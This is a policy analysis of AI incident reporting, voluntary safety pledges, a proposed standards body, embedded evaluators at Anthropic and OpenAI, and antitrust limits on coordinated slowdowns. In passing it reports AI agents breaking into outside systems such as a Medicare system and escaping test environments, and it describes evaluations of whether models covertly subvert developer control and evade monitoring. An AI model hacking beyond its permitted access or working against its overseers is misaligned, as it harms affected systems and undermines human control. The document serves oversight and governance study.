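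Both laws offer a partial remedy by allowing the state to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. A developer would then report once, to the federal government, which runs the channel, and New York would still get a copy. This would also end the odd arrangement in which a state emergency office receives the first account of what could become a diplomatic incident.

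The Chinese measures require the operator of the affected network to report an incident, so Beijing should hear when an American agent damages an important Chinese system. They don't require a Chinese developer to report that its agent has broken into a hospital in Ohio, because the affected network is American. Other Chinese rules might, but under these measures alone Beijing would be better informed about harm done to China than about harm coming from China, which is what it would need to know to warn the other side.

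Contact details also matter, as Services Australia's mailbox showed. New York's law requires each large developer to give the state three named contacts who must answer questions from its office or from other government bodies. If a foreign government found an unfamiliar agent in its networks and asked Washington about it, American officials would know whom to call. The law doesn't give developers a similar list of contacts in foreign governments.

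### Guarded reports and late ones

The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad legal duties make companies share less, and it wants the firms that will have to report to help define what is reportable. Australia had already passed laws in 2024 limiting how agencies could use information that firms volunteered after a cyber incident, because some firms had held back for fear that regulators or prosecutors would use it against them. The law firm Ashurst warned that these limits would not necessarily stop a criminal investigation.

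After OpenAI came forward in Australia, the government set up a task force to examine, among other things, whether the company had committed a crime. The November review proposed considering a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm. Other companies' lawyers may well respond by advising their clients to report late and disclose as little as possible.

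But the Medicare notice was voluntary and still late. No law would have penalised OpenAI for reporting its agent's behaviour too soon, yet it took four weeks and sent the notice to a public mailbox. Some of the delay may have been honest checking, though that doesn't explain why nobody mentioned the matter to the deputy prime minister. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Opposing it two weeks into a scandal would have been awkward, but his statement at least suggests that the company thinks it could accept such a duty.

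Aviation offers better evidence on how to get people to report their own mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no established way for the warning to reach TWA's.

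The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes identifying details before it shares anything. The FAA doesn't use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. It also waives the penalty for many accidental violations if the pilot reports within ten days. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

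The pilots' reluctance supports the Forum's argument that people say less to someone who can punish them. But American operators must still notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents, and the NASA system does not replace that duty. Reports of crashes and near misses therefore go to different recipients under different rules. The Forum recommends much the same arrangement for AI, so the aviation record supports its case for separate channels much more strongly than any case for making reports of serious incidents voluntary.

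NASA's popular method of removing names from voluntary incident reports would be harder to copy in AI. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, so a report without names could have come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a description of an agent's escape could identify its developer to anyone in the field. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people didn't report it.

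The bigger difference is that the protection goes to the pilot who files the report. The closest equivalent at an AI company would be the engineer who notices a near miss. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell federal authorities or the state's attorney general about a substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting route. However, an engineer who had seen the Medicare break-in might have struggled to describe it as a catastrophic risk, and reporting to a regulator is still more frightening than reporting to NASA.

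Even if reports are confidential, a strict deadline that starts at discovery could reward companies for not looking for incidents. OpenAI learned about the Medicare incident because it searched old records, and a company that never searches has nothing to report. A reporting law would therefore work better alongside a duty to monitor agents and keep records of what they do. Australia is considering obligations that include safety controls throughout a model's development, which could cover such a duty.

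The case for compulsory reporting is strongest when an incident reaches someone else's system, because the system's owner can't fix a flaw they don't know about and the developer gains little by disclosing it. The developer could send the victim and the authorities a first notice within 72 hours, as short as the form New York requires, and explain the incident later. It could report near misses that stay inside the company to a confidential body with no power to issue fines.

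Even with that division, Australia still has to decide whether prosecutors of its proposed offence can use a developer's first notice as evidence against the developer. If they can, lawyers will check every sentence before the notice is sent, and the 72-hour deadline will be hard to meet. The government could bar that use of the notice while leaving prosecutors free to gather their own evidence, and could punish companies that send the notice late.

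## Safety pledges signed at the White House and in Seoul

Where no law governs what AI companies do, governments have often asked a group of them to sign the same list of promises. The Biden administration did so in 2023, the British and South Korean governments in 2024, and the Trump administration in September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed all three lists.

### What the companies promised

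Seven companies accepted eight commitments at the White House in July 2023. They agreed to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, and to have outsiders do the same (red-teaming). They also agreed to share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect the weights of unreleased models, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The remaining commitments were to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and use AI to work on problems such as climate change.

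Eight more companies joined that September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the commitments as "an important bridge to government action". Apple signed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

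President Biden issued an executive order that built on the commitments, and Trump later rescinded it. But nobody revoked the companies' promises, as Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The companies had said they would keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force, so most of the promises probably still formally apply.

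The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any already on the market, so a company could have released a model exactly as capable as GPT-4 without any of the promises applying to it. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own current best.

The Seoul commitments, announced on 21 May 2024, had a deadline and a more international list of signatories. The 16 companies included Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The government added more signatories on 7 February 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

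Each company agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the French summit of February 2025. The framework must set thresholds for the risks the company would consider intolerable and explain how the company will keep its models below them. In the extreme case, a company that can't do so promises not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. Under the full text, reproduced in the policy database AGORA (2024), the company takes advice from its home government "as appropriate" and must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in its assessments. It may change its approach if it publishes its reasons. So a company with a model close to a threshold could apparently keep its pledge by moving the threshold and explaining why.

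President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier sets of pledges, did not sign. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and commits the companies to four layers of controls and audits.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
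|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies, in three groups | 16 companies at first, with others added by February 2025 | Six companies and President Trump |
| Central promise | Eight commitments on testing, security and public trust | Publish a safety framework, and hold back a model whose risks stay above the company's threshold | Four layers of controls and audits |
| Deadline | None | The French summit of February 2025, for the framework | None |
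| Public product | Reports on what models can and can't do | The framework | None |
| Who checks | No one in particular | No outside body in particular | An outside auditor or evaluator that works with the company |

### Scoring the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They looked for the answers in the public documents of all 16 signatories, up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about three quarters of them, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments, which didn't specify, for example, what a company must do to "advance privacy".

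The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

This doesn't show that membership of the Forum makes companies keep their promises. The list of promises described the work of a large AI developer, and some of them made little sense for companies that mostly don't train their own models. The first seven signatories also scored an average of 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were closer to what the first group already did. If so, much of the high scoring reflects little change in what companies did.

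The companies' average score was lowest for protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17 percent in their summary, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero. Their detailed results, however, give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23 percent and leaves 10 companies with zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three tests, and Amazon and Google each met one.

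### What public documents can't show

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. The companies had agreed to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, and describing their security in detail may help thieves.

The score on model weights is probably the most misleading for this reason. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* describes weights as the core intellectual property behind an AI system, and American officials have warned that China may try to steal them. A company whose weights are stolen gives a rival a product that cost a fortune to build, so it has a strong motive to guard them even if it never promised to. The low score seems more likely to reflect how little companies say about their security than poor security, although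 a company concerned only with its own losses may do too little to protect everyone else.

Secrecy is a much weaker explanation for the low scores on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The average was 34 percent, and by the study's count eight companies scored zero. A company that offers such rewards wants people to know about them, so if researchers can't find an offer, it probably doesn't exist or doesn't cover AI. Salesforce, for instance, got no credit because it cited its reward programme as a way of meeting the commitment but did not specify that the programme included its AI systems.

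The method can also score companies too highly. Wang and colleagues relied only on what companies published about themselves, leaving out press reports and leaks. A company that claims to restrict access to its weights could get the point without anyone inspecting its servers. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child abuse material.

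The study also doesn't measure what companies would have done without the pledge. It suggests that companies publish a report six months after signing, describing what they did about each promise, partly so that outsiders can see whether anything changed.

### Promises that companies keep

The scores for individual promises only partly support the intuition that companies will keep promises that have a date and end in a public document, and neglect those that are burdensome and that nobody can see.

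| Part of the 2023 commitments | Companies that publicly showed it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Publish what their models can do | 16 |
| Join or set up a body for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Take part in a body that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Publish safety evaluations | 5 |
| Give governments information that is not public | 2 |
| Red-team for every kind of risk on the list | 2 |

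All 16 companies published what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Describing a model's capabilities is also good advertising, whereas a safety evaluation takes work and its results can put customers off. Visibility alone doesn't explain the difference, because both tasks belong to the same commitment and end in a public document.

The companies' record on sharing information also looks better when judged by memberships than by what they disclosed. All 16 had joined a body for sharing information, a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute that was easy to join. But only seven belonged to a body that, as far as the researchers could see, was sharing information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had given the government information that wasn't already public, through their testing agreements with the institute.

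None of the 2023 promises had a deadline, so the scores can't show whether deadlines help. In November 2023, at the first AI safety summit, held by Britain at Bletchley Park, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release, again without a deadline. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the British institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). OpenAI and Anthropic have since worked closely with the institute, so the report may have described a delay more than a refusal. But without a deadline, a company that had given no access after six months could still say it meant to.

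The Seoul pledge gave signatories until the French summit to publish a safety framework. After that, anyone could check whether a company was late by looking for the document. The deadline didn't make it easier to check the more important promise, to hold back a dangerous model. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept that promise unless a model crosses a threshold and the company admits it.

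The deadline also mattered less for companies that already had a safety framework, since the pledge required much more of those without one. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the time of the summit, named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as companies that already had such documents. An OpenAI representative welcomed the commitments by comparing them with the framework her company had adopted the year before.

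The post described the Seoul pledge as more real than almost any other kind of pledge, but complained that people mostly noticed which companies had a framework and paid almost no attention to what the frameworks contained or whether companies followed them. If outsiders reward a company simply for having a framework, its staff have little reason to write a demanding one.

Signing a pledge doesn't guarantee good practice. xAI and Mistral AI signed in Seoul and later got failing grades from the Future of Life Institute, though the grades cover safety work as a whole and don't prove that either company broke the pledge.

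### The four layers of the 2026 accord

The accord followed a summer of security incidents during AI testing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment into someone else's systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The six signatories promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Read literally, this promise allows no exceptions, and the recent incidents at three of the companies showed that they could not meet it.

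Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the companies' commitment to "robust" internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The White House accord doesn't define "robust" or set any thresholds. If a company discovers during training that its model can help design a nerve agent, it has kept its promise to monitor the model, and the accord doesn't specify what it must do next. The Seoul text at least requires a company to name a point at which it would stop.

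Each company will also "empower" an internal team to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. The accord doesn't specify whom the team answers to, how long a repair may take or whether the team can delay a release. A company could therefore meet this promise with a small junior team that has no power to stop a launch. The 2023 commitments also included empowering safety teams, and Wang and colleagues gave only Google and Inflection credit for that. Google had made safety assessments part of its process for launching a model, a kind of detail the accord lacks.

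The external auditor or evaluator is the most promising part of the accord, because an outsider may notice problems that a company's own staff have learned to ignore. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Without a shared method, results from different companies would be hard to compare. The accord also doesn't define "independent", so an evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer might still call itself independent.

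The auditor's task is also narrow. It must assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company plans to review one in every thousand sessions in which its agents use the internet, and does so, the auditor can accurately report that the control is working, even if an agent breaks into a hospital's computer network during one of the other 999. The audit would be much more useful if the auditor also judged whether the plan was good enough, but the published wording doesn't require that.

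Finally, each company will have an independent board committee that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. This could matter a good deal, because directors can overrule a chief executive who wants to launch on time. But the accord again doesn't define independence, and in a company whose founder controls most of the votes, directors who oppose the founder may not stay on the board for long. The committee also has no stated duty to tell the government or the public what it learns.

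On the day they signed, the companies' leaders told reporters that they were committed to these standards. They also agreed to meet regularly to write common standards, which has since become part of the plan for an industry standards body. In November, OpenAI decided to let outside evaluators work inside the company. This fits the accord's promise of outside scrutiny, though OpenAI might well have done it anyway.

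The accord sets no date by which a company must have an auditor or a board committee, so an observer in November 2026 couldn't call any signatory late. On the day he signed the accord, Trump did give federal agencies a deadline. He ordered them to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and to propose a federal definition of the term within 60 days.

### A first draft of a law, or a substitute for one

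The companies that signed the accord accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and they commit to the steps whether or not that happens. Supporters of the Seoul commitments had made a similar case, including Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, who thought the commitments helped lay the foundation for regulation in individual countries.

The argument for this is sensible. If six companies hire auditors and set up board committees, they will learn what an audit costs and which questions an outsider can answer. Lawmakers could then base a rule on practices that already work, and the companies would find it harder to call the rule impossible. California has already done something similar by making large developers' safety frameworks enforceable.

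Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports a more commercial reason from Mark Zuckerberg, who stressed that the public needs confidence that the technology works as intended. Customers who hear about one company's runaway agents may stop trusting every company, so the signatories share an interest in looking careful. That interest may be strong enough to make them admit auditors, but a company could also look careful through good publicity alone.

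*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington that is usually wary of regulation, describes the accord as in many ways a positive step and a possible building block for regulation, but finds the government's role unclear. That criticism is fair, because although the president signed the document alongside the companies, all four layers describe work for the companies and none gives a public official anything to inspect.

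The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Baker Botts adds that some commentators doubt whether the controls are strict or clear enough, and that the controls don't seem to apply to the rest of the industry. A developer that never signed can avoid paying for an auditor, which gives it a small advantage over signatories that comply.

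To address the lack of enforcement, Londono suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish companies that break their promises. The FTC polices deceptive business practices, and a company that advertises an independent audit but never has one may be deceiving its customers. The FTC has already opened an investigation into several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A White House task force, with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as a vice chair, is also considering how existing liability laws might apply to these companies.

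This kind of enforcement works best on the specific parts of the accord. Investigators can establish whether a company has an outside auditor or a board committee, but they would struggle to prove that its controls were not "robust". This gives a company that fears the FTC a reason to describe its controls as vaguely as possible.

The accord could also delay a law. Trump has repeatedly rejected broad federal legislation and praised what he calls "tremendous self-policing". An agreement signed by the industry's most powerful people makes that position easier to defend. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but said governments would have to add regulation to them.

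Ferguson has warned that big companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that work as a "moat" against competitors. The signatories are among the richest companies in the world and can easily afford auditors, but a start-up with thirty employees might not be able to. If Congress copied the accord into law, it could protect the six companies from competition as well as protect the public from their models. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by applying the duties only to companies that train the most capable models, much as California and New York have done.

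The companies could make their present promises easier to check without waiting for a law. Each could publish the name of its auditor, what the auditor may examine, and the date of the auditor's first report to the board. A customer or an FTC investigator could then tell whether the audit had taken place, and the information would not help a thief or a competitor.

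## The 2026 attempt to agree on standards, outside evaluators and pace

The White House accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to hiring an outside auditor or evaluator, but it doesn't define a good audit. Three signatories, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were already discussing a body that could write common standards. That autumn Anthropic and OpenAI also let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and their chief executives called for slower development. They have made more progress on outside evaluation than on common standards or slowing development.

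### A standards body without a government

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States set up a body to test the most capable AI systems before their public launch. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. He thought the industry would have to provide most of the funding, because good technical staff and large-scale tests are expensive. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had begun talking before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on 12 September.

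FINRA is a private organisation funded by the firms it regulates, but the law generally requires brokerages that deal with the American public to join. A brokerage therefore can't avoid an inspection by resigning and still carry on trading. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules.

The AI companies first wanted a body with federal oversight too. The White House considered a regulator run jointly with the industry and drafted an executive order to create it. The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes the stall more generally to a lack of support inside the administration.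 The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. Meta and Nvidia both signed the September accord, so Zuckerberg and Huang may object less to auditors than to an authority that could require them.

By late September the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. 李 lists four intended tasks:

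- support tests by outside organisations before a model's release
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made
- certify auditors and auditing firms

The last two would fill gaps in the accord, which leaves words such as "independent" undefined. SAFA could decide, for example, that an auditor no longer counts as independent once a fifth of its income comes from one developer.

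The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also run tests itself. Some members thought the Commerce Department's testing centre lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models, a plausible concern given its budget of $10 million a year. They wanted SAFA's tests to supplement the centre's, but nobody had settled how SAFA and the centre would divide the work.

Nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers either. Without a law like the one behind FINRA, a company that failed an audit could leave. Losing its certificate would matter only if, for example, banks refused to buy uncertified models or insurers charged more to cover them. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and weak enforcement is the most obvious reason to agree with him.

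The group considered former officials from both parties as possible leaders, including Condoleezza Rice, George W. Bush's secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Joe Biden. Some of those being considered had not yet heard from the group. By early December no established news outlet appears to have reported a launch, although some aggregator sites claimed there had been one. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding one.

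### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

A company can invite in an outside evaluator without the agreement of other companies, which a standards body needs. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to inviting one in. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access".

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind July's break-in at Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before selling it. Tests of the model alone can't show whether the company's monitoring covers every place where staff use the model, or what happens after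 an alarm. Apollo sells its services as an evaluator, so it benefits if companies accept this argument, but the summer's incidents support it.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators include financial independence. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fee, but a harsh report could also damage the partnership, which both companies hope to profit from.

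The arrangement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, is considerably stronger. Anthropic announced it on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

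Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, though it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

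Anthropic compares this to bank regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank examiner works for a government that can order the bank to change, and the bank can't dismiss the examiner, whereas Anthropic could presumably end its arrangement with METR. METR's freedom to publish gives it some protection, because the public would notice if Anthropic dismissed it after a critical report.

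No other evaluator has this much freedom at Anthropic. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the lowest of the company's three levels of access. It carries out limited reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators on the middle level see more and can publish without approval.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training), depending on their task.

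METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks a lot like contract work.

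Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives the project's size and length, and Mowshowitz quotes its publication terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it |
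| Talking to staff | As with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Freely with pre-approved staff; with others, only after involving OpenAI |
| Publication | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Explaining the limits | May say whether redactions were justified | May say how redactions and missing access affected the conclusions |

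The rule on conversations matters most. Suppose an engineer knows that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend to save computing power. At Anthropic, she could mention it to someone from METR over lunch. At OpenAI, if she isn't on the approved list, Apollo's staff would have to involve the company before discussing it with her properly. Apollo could publish her account only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could still report the refusal.

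Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

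OpenAI's staff have another reason to be careful. Some weeks before the announcement, the company dismissed three employees who worked on safety, for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but even if OpenAI's version is true, the dismissals may well discourage engineers from talking to assessors.

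There is a reasonable case for some restrictions, because METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic and its staff could accidentally reveal one company's secrets to the other. But that is a better argument for excluding particular subjects, as Anthropic does, than for approving individual employees.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. He also argues that it falls short of Altman's promise but plausibly satisfies the White House accord. That seems right. The accord asks only for an outside auditor or evaluator, and its signatories agreed on 3 December to hire one by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

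The two chief executives agreed on the phrase "employee-like access" without settling how it would apply, a form of agreement that Sunstein described. Nobody had defined the phrase, so each company later decided for itself what it required. A short list of minimum terms would have made Altman's promise much easier to check. SAFA could write such a list if it starts work.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. No published account of either programme appears to describe an evaluator with the power to stop a training run or delay a release.

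### Why a slowdown depends on rivals

Amodei made his commitment on evaluators in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that also called for slower development of advanced models. The essay followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei's call. On 23 September Altman told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down.

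President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips that developers train their models on, called talk of AI destroying humanity irresponsible and unscientific. The leaders of four major developers have endorsed a slower pace but have not published an agreement on what to slow down, by how much or for how long.

A company that lets in an outside evaluator gets most of the benefit whatever its competitors do. If Anthropic lets METR examine its monitoring and OpenAI lets nobody in, Anthropic still learns where its monitoring fails and can show the report to a cautious customer. The evaluation takes staff time and poses some risk to Anthropic's secrets, but the company can keep training and selling models in the meantime.

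A pause is different because it does little good unless rivals pause too. Suppose two developers each plan to release a model in March that could help criminals break into hospitals' computer systems, and each needs until June to build proper safeguards. If both wait, the hospitals are safer and neither developer gains an advantage over the other. If only one waits, it loses customers to its competitor for three months, and the hospitals are little safer because criminals still get a dangerous model in March. Each developer may therefore release in March because it expects the other to, even if it wants both to wait.

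Anthropic's record shows how hard it is for one company to keep such a promise alone. In February 2026, seven months before Amodei's essay, the company removed its promise to pause. The essay is consistent with that decision if Anthropic thinks a pause by one company achieves little and a pause by all of them achieves a lot, though a critic could still call it hypocritical. Both would also fit a company that likes the idea of slowing down but doesn't want to go first.

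A company can still slow down alone as far as its own interests justify. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A developer facing such a lawsuit has good reason to be more careful even if every competitor speeds up. Competitors need to agree only on caution beyond what self-interest justifies, which mostly benefits other people.

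A pause would also hurt some developers more than others. A three-month pause for everyone would keep the leader ahead, which the others may resent. If the pause covered only the most capable models, the others could use the time to catch up, and the leader would object.

A company willing to pause would still want to know that the others had stopped. An evaluator from METR inside each company could confirm to competitors that a large training run had ended, without revealing anything about the model. But METR's work on alignment at OpenAI covers one selected run, so it couldn't rule out that another had started elsewhere in the company. METR would need much broader access before a competitor could rely on its confirmation.

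The problem is even harder with China, where no evaluator of this kind is known to work inside the leading developers. The published results of the September summit between Trump and Xi contained no commitment on pace. A purely American pause would do little to reassure an American developer that fears DeepSeek more than it fears OpenAI.

### What competition law allows

For American developers, a joint pause might also be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to produce less is a classic example. Good motives are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

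Sharing technical warnings is legally much safer. In 2014, a year before Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, the Justice Department and the FTC said in a policy statement that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. The statement covers technical details, such as the signs of an attack and the measures that stop it, but not prices, output, customers, costs or business plans.

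A law firm's note on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, applies the distinction to AI. Telling another developer how a jailbreak works looks much like the sharing that the 2014 statement describes, while discussing when to release the next models or how much to spend on training involves output and strategy. A developer may slow its own work as much as it likes, but agreeing with another developer to slow down is riskier.

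Many of the plans discussed in 2026 fall between a shared warning and an agreed pause. For example, a SAFA rule that every frontier model must pass an outside test before release wouldn't set anyone's release date, but a two-month test would delay every product the rule covered. The rule would be easier to defend if each company still decided when to submit and release its models.

Companies with a plan like this can ask the Justice Department for a business review. Before acting, they describe the plan in writing and supply the information the department needs. The department then states in a letter whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. It publishes the request and its reply, though companies can ask it to keep sensitive supporting material confidential. It may also decline to give a view, and a favorable letter does not prevent it from suing later.

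| | What companies get | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| General guidance | An explanation of which kinds of cooperation the agencies are unlikely to challenge | Whether a particular plan fits; courts, states and private plaintiffs need not follow it |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's current intentions about one plan | The department can change its mind, and others can still sue |
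| Exemption passed by Congress | Protection in law for the conduct it covers | Whether Congress would pass one, and what the companies might do under it |

People also talk about a safe harbour for companies that cooperate on safety. Its strength would depend on who granted it. Congress can write one into law, but an agency can only promise how it will use its own powers.

Current and former antitrust enforcers mostly see no need for an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law can accommodate coordination on safety. He said anyone from a frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". The department is reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under Biden, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". He also thought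 AI companies could deliver safe products without coordinating.

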